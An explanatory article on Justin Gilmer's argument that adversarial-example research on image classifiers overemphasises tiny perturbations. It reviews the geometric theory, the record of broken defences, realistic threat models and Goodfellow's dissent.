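# Justin Gilmer on what adversarial example research should study

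## Adversarial examples and Gilmer's objection to how they were studied

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker designs to make a machine learning model err. Most research on them has studied images altered so slightly that a person cannot see the change, but that a model misclassifies. Between 2018 and 2020, Justin Gilmer, then a researcher at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, argued that this work was studying the wrong thing. He held that tiny changes lead only to the nearest of the many errors a model makes anyway. He wanted security claims to be based on realistic attackers, and he wanted researchers to ask why models fail on inputs unlike their training data.

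### Classifiers and the 2013 discovery

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture, as a list of pixel brightness values, and returns one label from a fixed set. This research often uses three collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 3,072 numbers each) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce its loss on training pictures. The loss is a score that rises as the classifier gives less weight to the correct label.

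They then try the model on pictures it has not seen. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that the usual test assumes training and test pictures come independently from the same source. The test error is the share of these randomly drawn test inputs that the model gets wrong. Gilmer and his co-authors describe it using the error set E, which contains every input the model misclassifies. Test error is then μ(E), the probability that a randomly drawn input is in E.

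That number doesn't show where the errors are. For any input x, d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest error in E. If a model has few errors, one might expect them to be far from most ordinary pictures.

That expectation failed in 2013. Goodfellow says that until about then, classifiers made so many mistakes that few people were interested in another way to fool them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a prominent network of the time, labelled correctly. For each photograph x, they picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel within the valid range of 0 to 1. The altered photographs looked just like the originals, but AlexNet classified all the ones shown in the paper as ostriches. The average distortion over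 64 photographs was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network with a 1.64% test error on MNIST. Distortions chosen to fool it on each digit, averaging 0.058 in size, made it misclassify every training digit, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Many of the adversarial inputs also fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data. Battista Biggio and others had published related attacks earlier the same year.

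### Small changes, and how to find them

A norm measures the size of a change. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. If an attacker changes a three-pixel picture from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.23, 0.46 and 0.90, the changes are 0.03, −0.04 and 0. Their l2 size is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05, and their l-infinity size is 0.04.

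An lp perturbation is a change whose size, measured by one of these norms, stays below a limit ε (epsilon). With ε = 0.045, the attacker's change would be allowed under l-infinity but not under l2. The two measures differ much more on real pictures. If an attacker changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.031, a common limit in the literature, the l-infinity size is 0.031 and the l2 size is about 1.7.

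An attacker finds a harmful perturbation by computing a gradient, which shows whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step. They explained that this works because many small changes add up. If a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight of typical size m and sums the results, changes of size ε that all push the same way shift the total by ε × m × n. With ε = 0.031, m = 0.1 and n = 3,072, that is about 9.5. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.17. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and pulls the picture back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it.

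Adversarial training turns this search into a defence: engineers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct label for each altered picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single problem, with θ for the parameters, y for the correct label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss:

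min over θ of the average, over pairs (x, y), of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack performs the inner maximization, and training performs the outer minimization. An early version of this training by Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack and cut the error rate on attacked MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used the many-step attack. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their models were more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

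### Two meanings of one term

Szegedy and colleagues used "adversarial example" for a slightly altered version of a picture that the model had handled correctly. Later definitions often required the change to be small. For instance, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that is close to the original and that the model gets wrong. A precise name for this narrow kind is "small-perturbation adversarial example".

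Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the 2013 paper, but by 2018 he preferred to use it for any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision system tagged only as "material". He looked for a setting that would confuse the model and didn't perturb anything. Under this broader definition an attacker can fail, so a model's error rate on adversarial examples can be measured, whereas under the narrower one it is 100% by definition.

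Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted the broad definition because it emphasizes the adversary who supplies the input rather than any special property of the input. This matters for security because a spammer who wants to get an advertisement past a filter has no reason to start from a random picture and nudge its pixels; he can compose a new image from scratch. Another attacker might send an ordinary photograph that the model happens to get wrong. A defence against tiny perturbations may leave both attacks as effective as before, yet Gilmer and colleagues found a great many papers that equated robustness to such perturbations with security.

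Researchers had a practical reason to study the narrow version. Scoring a classifier on an arbitrary new picture requires a person to supply the right label, which is slow and expensive, but a picture very close to a labelled one can be given the same label. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, calls the resulting contest a toy game and compares it to the fruit fly in biology. He considers it clear, difficult and good for basic research, but not a model of real attacks. Gilmer agreed that the game did not represent practical security, but the two differed over how much it was worth on other grounds.

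### The record of defences by 2018

The toy game had become routine by then. Gilmer and colleagues inferred a common set-up from well over fifty defence papers and named it the standard rules. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random input from the data and may add only a perturbation with an lp norm smaller than ε. The usual score is adversarial robustness, the share of inputs that have no error within distance ε, written as P[d(x, E) > ε].

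Nobody could measure this score exactly on large networks, since finding the nearest error is computationally intractable in general. Researchers instead ran an attack and counted how often it failed, so a poor attack made a poor defence look strong. Athalye and colleagues showed how common this was. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, whose inventors claimed that they withstood an attacker with full access to the model, and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Some of these defences passed the picture through a step that has no usable derivative, and others altered it at random before classifying it. Both methods left the attack without a reliable direction to search in, but did not remove the errors.

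Athalye and colleagues repaired the search by substituting a smooth approximation for steps with no usable derivative when computing the gradient, and by averaging over the randomness in random defences. They circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack when measured without added adversarial training. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that this work and two earlier studies by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported.

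Adversarial training had held up when other researchers tested it. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, in line with the original claim. Researchers had also tried many times to break Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model within its l-infinity limit, without success. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that they knew of no other defence, among hundreds of papers, whose robustness figures a third party had confirmed. Still, the success was modest, because the CIFAR-10 model got more than half of the attacked pictures wrong, and other researchers had fooled the MNIST model with small perturbations under a different norm.

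Athalye and colleagues concluded from this record that defences should be tested with better attacks, and published their methods so that others could do so. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that better attacks would end the cycle, and thought it unwise for a field to rely so heavily on one score that later work kept overturning. The failures alone are not enough to settle this disagreement. A quantity can be hard to measure and still worth measuring, so Gilmer needed a further argument that this one was the wrong target.

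### Gilmer and his papers

Gilmer came to the subject from pure mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Google Researcher, Long Out of Math, Cracks Devilish Problem About Sets*, he studied combinatorics, finished his doctorate at Rutgers University in 2015 under Michael Saks, decided against an academic career and taught himself to program. The article is about a result he posted in November 2022, while working at Google, on the union-closed sets conjecture, a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

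Gilmer developed his argument about adversarial examples over roughly two years. In January 2018 he and six colleagues, including Goodfellow, released *Adversarial Spheres*, a study of artificial data for which they could prove how test error limits the distance to the nearest error. The later version on the preprint server arXiv is titled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The paper on the rules of the game followed in July 2018, written with Ryan Adams, Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl. Goodfellow set out his disagreements in passages under his own name, so not every statement in the paper reflects the views of all five.

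In January 2019, Nicolas Ford and Gilmer, as equal contributors, released the paper on noise with Carlini and Ekin Cubuk, extending the geometric argument to real images. In it, the four use "adversarial example" only for nearby errors. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) presented the work that year at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, with Gilmer now listed first. Also in 2019, he and Dan Hendrycks published a short comment in the online journal Distill urging researchers to broaden their definition of robustness. He stated his view most bluntly in *The Robustness Problem*, the slides for a talk he gave at Stanford in early 2020. By then he put the number of papers on the phenomenon at more than 2,000.

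His position comes down to three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Errors imply a nearby error. If a model's test error is above zero, its error set is not empty, and some point of that set is the nearest one to any given input. In data with many dimensions that point can be very close to almost every input even when errors are rare. A small distance is then no sign of a peculiar defect.
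- Security needs realistic attackers. Anyone who presents a defence as a security measure should state a threat model, meaning an explicit account of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and should connect it to a system that somebody might attack.
- Distribution shift is the problem to study. The term covers any difference between the inputs a model learned from and those it meets in use. One measurable part of it is corruption robustness, a model's accuracy on pictures with random alterations such as noise, blur or fog. If nearby errors are a symptom of the wider failure, Gilmer reasoned, researchers should measure and reduce the failure itself and stop defending against the nearest error.

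## How a small error rate implies a nearby error

To support his first claim, Gilmer and his co-authors used the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to explain why rare errors should lie within a tiny distance of almost every input.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues wanted data whose distribution they knew exactly, so that they could calculate where errors must lie. They chose points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Each point is a list of n numbers, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point came from. It can do this perfectly by computing the point's distance from the centre and comparing it with any value between 1 and 1.3.

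With n = 500, they trained a standard ReLU neural network on 50 million points. It made no errors on 10 million new random points from each sphere. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after every step so that it stayed on its sphere and kept its correct label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. These errors were on the data manifold, the region where real data lie, although some researchers had suggested that adversarial examples occur only off it. When the team repeated the training with fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, but a failed search can't prove that there are none.

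A simpler network shows how a model can be almost perfect and still have errors so close. This "quadratic network" squares the outputs of its hidden units and adds them up. After a rotation of the coordinates, it assigns a point z to the inner sphere whenever

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

The boundary is an ellipsoid, and it separates the spheres perfectly if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. A coefficient above 1 makes the ellipsoid cut inside the inner sphere along that axis, and one below 0.59 makes it extend past the outer sphere.

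The quadratic network reached a perfect solution when trained on an unlimited supply of fresh points. When trained on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, but well over half of its coefficients were outside the range. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500, while a figure caption gives 394. The wrong coefficients do little harm on random points because the length of such a point is spread over all 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average coefficient times the squared radius. With an average of 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, safely on either side of 1. An attacker causes an error by shifting a point's length into the coordinates whose coefficients are too large or too small.

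Gilmer and colleagues also started a quadratic network at a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss fell, but more and more coefficients drifted out of range, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training minimized the average loss, which very rare errors hardly affect.

### Why rearranging the errors does not help

The theorem in the paper covers every possible classifier for this dataset. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, up to a half. The mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most of the order of

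Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof relies on the arrangement of errors that keeps them as far as possible from the correctly classified points. A geometric result from 1977 shows that this arrangement is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Of all error sets of the same size, a cap has the fewest correctly classified points within a small distance of it. Scattering the same errors over many small patches would bring them closer to more points.

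In 500 dimensions, even a cap is close to almost every point on the sphere. Any single coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all of the surface lies within a few multiples of 0.045 of any given equator. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins only 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator, so a typical point is about 0.10 away from it. This is an instance of concentration of measure, which means that in some high-dimensional distributions, any set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost every point.

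The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as errors become rarer. At one error in ten million, the formula gives a distance of 0.23. That is little more than twice the distance at one error in a hundred, although errors are a hundred thousand times rarer.

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance to the nearest error was close to the largest the theorem allows. The ReLU network with no observed errors did less well, because its errors were nearer than its error rate required. A cap at distance 0.18 would cover about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere and so produce about 280 errors in the 10 million test points there, but the network made none.

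Other researchers soon described classifiers for the spheres that small perturbations do not fool. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, noted that a model built to ignore rotations needs just one training point from each sphere to classify all the others correctly. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, used the distances between training points. Two random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and 1.84 apart on the outer one. Linking every pair that is at most slightly more than 1.41 apart joins the inner points into one connected cluster and leaves the outer points isolated. Garg and colleagues proved that this pattern yields a nearly perfect classifier, even against perturbations as large as an eighth of the gap between the spheres.

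These results are compatible with the theorem. The rotation-proof model makes no errors. The graph-based classifier's error rate μ shrinks exponentially as n grows, which makes Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) grow about as fast as √n, so the limit on the distance to the nearest error no longer shrinks. The results also show that the spheres are not hard in principle, since someone who knows the shape of the data can write down a solution that ordinary training fails to find.

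### Noise around a real picture

The sphere theorem can't be applied directly to photographs because nobody can write down their distribution. Ford and colleagues instead used a distribution they knew, the noisy copies of a single picture. They made each copy by adding a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, to each of the picture's n numbers. In high dimensions, the noise nearly always has an l2 length close to σ√n. Each copy keeps the picture's label, so μ is now the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong.

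Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the picture, at distance d. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the copy is an error when it exceeds d. Hence μ = Φ(−d/σ), and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

The paper works through a case with σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the noise has length 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. A model that fails on one in a hundred random changes of that length therefore has an error more than 20 times closer. In three dimensions the same noise would have length 0.17, so the nearest error would be farther away than a typical noisy copy. The distance to the error is the same in both cases, but it seems tiny in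 high dimensions because the noise is so much longer.

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the model got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most of the medians over groups of 50 pictures were close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

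The flat boundary describes typical distances well, but it can miss the closest error to a particular picture. At σ = 0.08, the ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a "poodle" error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

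### What is proved and what is measured

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is the counterpart of the cap result for pictures with normally distributed noise, and it needs no assumption about the boundary. If a model gets a fraction μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies wrong, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The median distance equals this bound when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues found that five models were already close to the bound. For the median distance to exceed 5 at σ = 0.6, a model would need an error rate in noise below 10⁻¹⁵.

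This theorem measures distance from a noisy copy, but most research on adversarial examples measures it from the clean picture. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model erred only on inputs more than 5.71 away from a certain clean picture. At σ = 0.1, the length of the noise is nearly always close to 5.54, and about 1% of noisy copies would be errors. A typical noisy copy would be within 0.2 of an error, consistent with the theorem, but the clean picture would have no errors within 5.7. The claim that clean pictures have nearby errors therefore depends on the measurements, which indicate that real boundaries are roughly flat.

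The same formula can also serve as a guarantee, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 for randomized smoothing. This method returns the label that the original model gives most often on noisy copies of the input (Głuch and Urbanke, 2019, *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*). If the model gives that label with a probability p above one half, no change to the input with an l2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer.

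One model violates the flat-boundary assumption. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, but Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate than an ordinary network in random noise, scoring 78.2% at σ = 0.3 against the ordinary network's 96.9%. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and the adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round each pixel to one or the other, which removes small changes. A defence can therefore move errors farther from clean images without making the model more accurate in noise. Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case, since both kinds of robustness improved together on CIFAR-10.

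### Whether image data force errors to be close

The spheres paper contains the first evidence that its theorem does not carry over to real data. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a hypothetical set of errors as far as possible from typical MNIST digits. They took the direction in which the digits vary most and counted the 1% farthest along it as errors. The mean distance to this set was 6.59, while the mean distance to the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate was only 1.3.

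The sphere is the same in every direction, so every flat cut that removes 1% of it is equally close to the rest. MNIST is stretched along about 100 of its 784 directions, and a cut across one of these can isolate 1% of the digits far from the others. A 1% error rate on MNIST therefore does not require errors to be nearby, and adversarial training can take advantage of this. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4%, twice that of the ordinary network, and an estimated mean distance to the nearest error of 5.0. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that robustness on MNIST could still improve without any fall in test error.

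Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues made this kind of search systematic in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They looked for sets of a given probability that grow as little as possible when you add every picture within distance ε. For l-infinity changes, they drew boxes around dense clusters of training pictures and counted everything outside the boxes as an error. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, they found an error set that contains 14% of test pictures and lies within ε of 29%. The adversarially trained model they used for comparison got 13% of unaltered pictures wrong and 53% wrong under attack. The gap was small on MNIST with ε = 0.3, where 8.3% of test pictures were within ε of the error set and the comparison model got 10.7% wrong under attack.

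Concentration of measure can account for at most 29 of those 53 percentage points, and a better search might lower that figure. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. They did not build a classifier whose errors fall in the set they found, and they note that learning one might be infeasible. One anonymous reviewer accepted the evidence against concentration but said that robustness could still be impossible for some other reason, according to NeurIPS's published reviews of *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019).

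Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. They call data "concentrated" when almost all of its probability lies in a tiny part of the input space. "Localized" is a less confusing word, because this is nearly the opposite of the situation on the spheres. They proved that if some classifier is robust to l2 changes of size ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, then at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability inside a volume that shrinks like e^(−nε). Localization alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same small region, but one exists if the classes are also well separated. Pal and colleagues suspect that photographs are like this, since people classify them robustly. Their proof gives no general method for finding the classifier.

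Later measurements support the idea that images are localized, but make the vulnerability of networks harder to explain. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compared the same pictures at several resolutions. As the number of pixels rose, each class took up an exponentially smaller part of the space, which should have made robust classification more feasible, yet attacks on a range of networks became easier. The study leaves open whether the cause is the interaction of geometry and data or the design of the networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, similarly treats the bound for the spheres as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It adds that a robust classifier may exist that efficient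 algorithms cannot find.

If the data don't force errors to be close, something about trained networks must cause them to be. One possible explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), a forum post that compares this explanation against the spheres, cites an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which a model trained only on adversarial examples did well on ordinary test pictures.

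In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation based on the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by adjusting the pixels of random noise until the network reached that confidence. Natural CIFAR-10 pictures of one class vary along roughly 10 to 20 dimensions. For a standard network, the "cat" set spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, and most of the samples looked like noise to a person. A set that spreads over so many dimensions passes close to any picture, including pictures of dogs and aeroplanes.

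Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, though even the best network's sets had about 250 dimensions. This fits Gilmer's view that nearby errors belong to a much larger body of errors, but it attributes those errors to what networks learn rather than to the shape of the data. However, the evidence across networks is a correlation, and adversarial training could shrink the sets and improve robustness independently.

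## Which attackers a defence should be tested against

Nearby errors matter for security only if somebody would gain from using them. In the rules paper, Gilmer and colleagues described general kinds of attacker, looked for real products and services that each might attack, and checked whether the standard rules fitted any of these cases.

### Describing an attacker

Attackers differ in what they want and what they know. An untargeted attacker succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted one needs a particular wrong label. Goodfellow's example of a targeted attacker is an intruder who needs the face recognition system at a secure building to identify him as someone with access. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, sometimes just a few times before the defender cuts him off.

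It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to choose a method first, the defender can collect examples of what it produces, train on them and usually win. If the defender goes first, the attacker can tailor inputs to the finished model, which is much harder to defend against. Many papers didn't state which order they assumed. Carlini and Wagner had broken many methods for detecting adversarial examples by adapting to them, and Gilmer and colleagues thought that clearer rules might have prevented this cycle of methods being proposed and then broken. In spam filtering, the game also repeats, with each side adjusting to the other.

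The largest part of their scheme concerns which inputs the attacker may submit:

| Permitted input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input in any way that keeps its content | Pirating a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that a person would take for a real input | Disguising a face to get past cameras and guards |
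| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries a certain payload | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate streaming copyrighted video has to get his stream past software that compares it with the original. His viewers want him to succeed and will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. In the face-recognition case, a group of people banned from a site need to get one member past the cameras. The guards don't know their faces but watch for odd behaviour. The group can choose any member and any believable disguise, so the result doesn't have to resemble an original picture.

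A malware author, like the spammer, can build the input from scratch, as long as the program still runs. Nobody is watching the phone thief, so he can hold anything in front of the camera.

### Why the standard rules fit none of these cases

A limit on the attacker supports a security claim only if something in the real situation enforces it. A defence may withstand every change smaller than ε, but an attacker who can make a larger change will do so. Researchers who defend the standard rules on security grounds therefore need a real case in which the attacker can make only tiny changes.

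Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service where an attack would work only if the change to the image were invisible, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps an attacker because it makes the attack easier to deny and may delay its discovery. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change that works can usually use a visible one or start from another image.

Even if someone found such a case, lp size would be a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but at a sharp edge between black and white it changes a pixel by the full range of 1, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031. Pictures at the same l2 distance from an original can look nearly identical to it or badly damaged. Raising the limit, ε, enough to allow the shifted photograph would also allow the damaged ones.

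Attackers also have easier options. Papers on defences often cited an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Altering a sign this way takes skill and may not fool the car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs even without an attacker.

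Other popular examples had similar problems. If a driver alters his number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, a person may well review the photograph, so the driver would do better with a retractable cover. Patterned glasses fool only the camera, so an impostor at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which fools the guard as well.

### The test set attack

In a test set attack, the attacker receives a random input, as under the standard rules, submits it unchanged and hopes the model gets it wrong. Every defence Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was open to this, because each had some test error. Many had more test error than an undefended model, since training against small perturbations often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

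In a hypothetical example, an undefended model is 95% accurate on ordinary pictures and a defended model is 87% accurate. An attacker who may submit ten random pictures has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one error from the undefended model and a 75% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁰) of getting one from the defended model.

An attacker needs no expertise to keep trying inputs until a model misclassifies one. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Some had photographed a granola bar or a traffic cone, and one had used a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They concluded that researchers should assume a rise in test error makes a system less secure, and that anyone who accepts such a rise should explain why the application can tolerate it. Their conclusion applies most clearly to attackers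 who can use any input that succeeds, because an attacker who needs one particular picture to get through can't switch to another.

### A leading defence under different rules

Nobody had broken Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model under its own l-infinity rules. Gilmer and colleagues then considered it under different rules, based on an attacker who wants to get humiliating pictures of a particular person past a social network's filter. The attacker can alter a picture as visibly as he likes, as long as the person remains recognizable. For MNIST, the equivalent requirement is that the digit stays readable.

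When the attacker could change the background without changing the digit, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It needed no access to the model's parameters and caused an error after a median of six tries.

Gilmer and his co-authors expected the model to fail, since Mądry and colleagues had trained it only against small changes. More importantly, a larger ε couldn't have solved the problem, because the altered pictures were so far from the originals that any lp limit wide enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits. The exercise shows that a model can get a top score under the standard rules and still have no protection against a less restricted attacker, though it doesn't show how a real content filter would perform.

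### What the paper recommends

Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to study realistic attackers or to give a reason other than security for studying tiny perturbations. For security work they made several suggestions:

- Base the threat model on at least one real system, and preferably on attacks that people already carry out. They praised an earlier spam filter whose designers had noticed spammers misspelling telltale words and built the filter to cope with that.
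- Start with simple attackers. If random lines defeat a model, a skilled attacker with the same freedom will defeat it too.
- Hold out whole families of transformations. Engineers might train a model on some kinds of content-preserving change and test it on others that it has never met. The result is an ordinary error rate, so it doesn't depend on a search for the worst case, although a clever attacker could still do better than the test suggests.
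- Look for "hardness inversion", where a defence scores better against a strictly stronger attacker. This is a sign that the test has gone wrong.
- Consider defences outside the classifier. A voice assistant can alert its owner whenever it receives a command, and a phone can check the depth and heat of a face as well as its picture. A social network can ban an account after one prohibited upload.

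Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no lp limit. A model has to label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. An attacker with full access to the model may submit any picture, and wins if all the human judges agree on what it shows and the model confidently gives the other label. A model can't win by always abstaining, because it has to classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. People have to judge every attack, so the organizers planned to accept only ten a day from each team.

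### Goodfellow's dissent

In the rules paper, Goodfellow's co-authors thought that a model that gets more of the input space wrong should be easier to attack. Goodfellow disagrees, saying that this volume of errors is irrelevant in most cases. In ordinary use, what matters is how often a model receives inputs it gets wrong. For security, it also matters how easily an attacker can find such an input, whether it works repeatedly and whether it fools other models too.

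Goodfellow's example is the one-step attack he and his colleagues published in 2014. The inputs it produces have zero volume, so a random draw would never hit one, yet nearly every undefended model fails on them. An attacker who has found one mistake can also send it repeatedly. In his lecture, Goodfellow said that of two models with the same volume of errors, he would choose the one whose mistakes are harder to find, less confident or less useful to the attacker.

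His objection shows that a low test error can't establish security by itself. He proposed choosing between models by estimating how often attacks will occur. Suppose that a share q of all inputs are attacks. In an invented example, an undefended model has 95% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% on attacked ones, while a defended model has 87% and 45%. They are equally accurate overall when

0.95(1 − q) = 0.87(1 − q) + 0.45q

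This gives q = 0.08/0.53, or about 15%. If attacks are rarer than that, the undefended model makes fewer mistakes. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers are equally likely to target either model.

The break-even share also depends on the defence's accuracy under attack, which later tests often lower. Goodfellow's real example was adversarial logit pairing, a defence he had helped to develop. On ImageNet it appeared worth using if attacks made up at least 7.1% of inputs. In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran a longer attack on the released models and measured 0.6% accuracy, against a published figure of 27.9% (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*). The defence's inventors replied that their figure came from other, unreleased models. In the invented example, if a better attack reduced accuracy under attack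 from 45% to 5%, the break-even share would rise from 15% to 62%.

Goodfellow also defended small perturbations as a subject for basic research. He had never meant the lp limit to represent invisibility, and wanted ε to be as large as possible while the original label still applied. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which he co-wrote, adds a scientific reason to study them. Small changes can make a model that beats people on ordinary pictures far less accurate than an uninformed person, which suggests that models and people make decisions in very different ways.

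The toy game had still disappointed Gilmer. He had hoped some simple method would win it and also work on inputs that are harder to label. Instead, the best defences came from training directly on the score, and they were not robust to other kinds of attack.

Even the assumption that an altered image keeps its original label can fail. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) tried to turn MNIST digits into different digits within the usual l-infinity limit of 0.3. People agreed that the digit had changed in 21% of cases. Models trained to withstand l-infinity changes gave the human label to these images less than 5% of the time. They had learned to ignore changes of that size, including some that turned one digit into another.

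### Ad-blockers, traffic signs and phishing pages

A few months after the rules paper, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) described an attacker with good reason to make nearly invisible changes. In *AdVersarial*, they studied ad-blockers that recognize advertisements by their appearance. The attacker is an advertising network that has to get a specific advertisement past the blocker. It can't keep trying new ones until one succeeds, so the test set attack is useless to it. The blocker runs in the user's browser, so the network can download and study it. The network also doesn't want the user to notice the changes. In direct reply to Gilmer and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues called the usual threat model "entirely appropriate" here. They fooled all seven visual detectors they tested.

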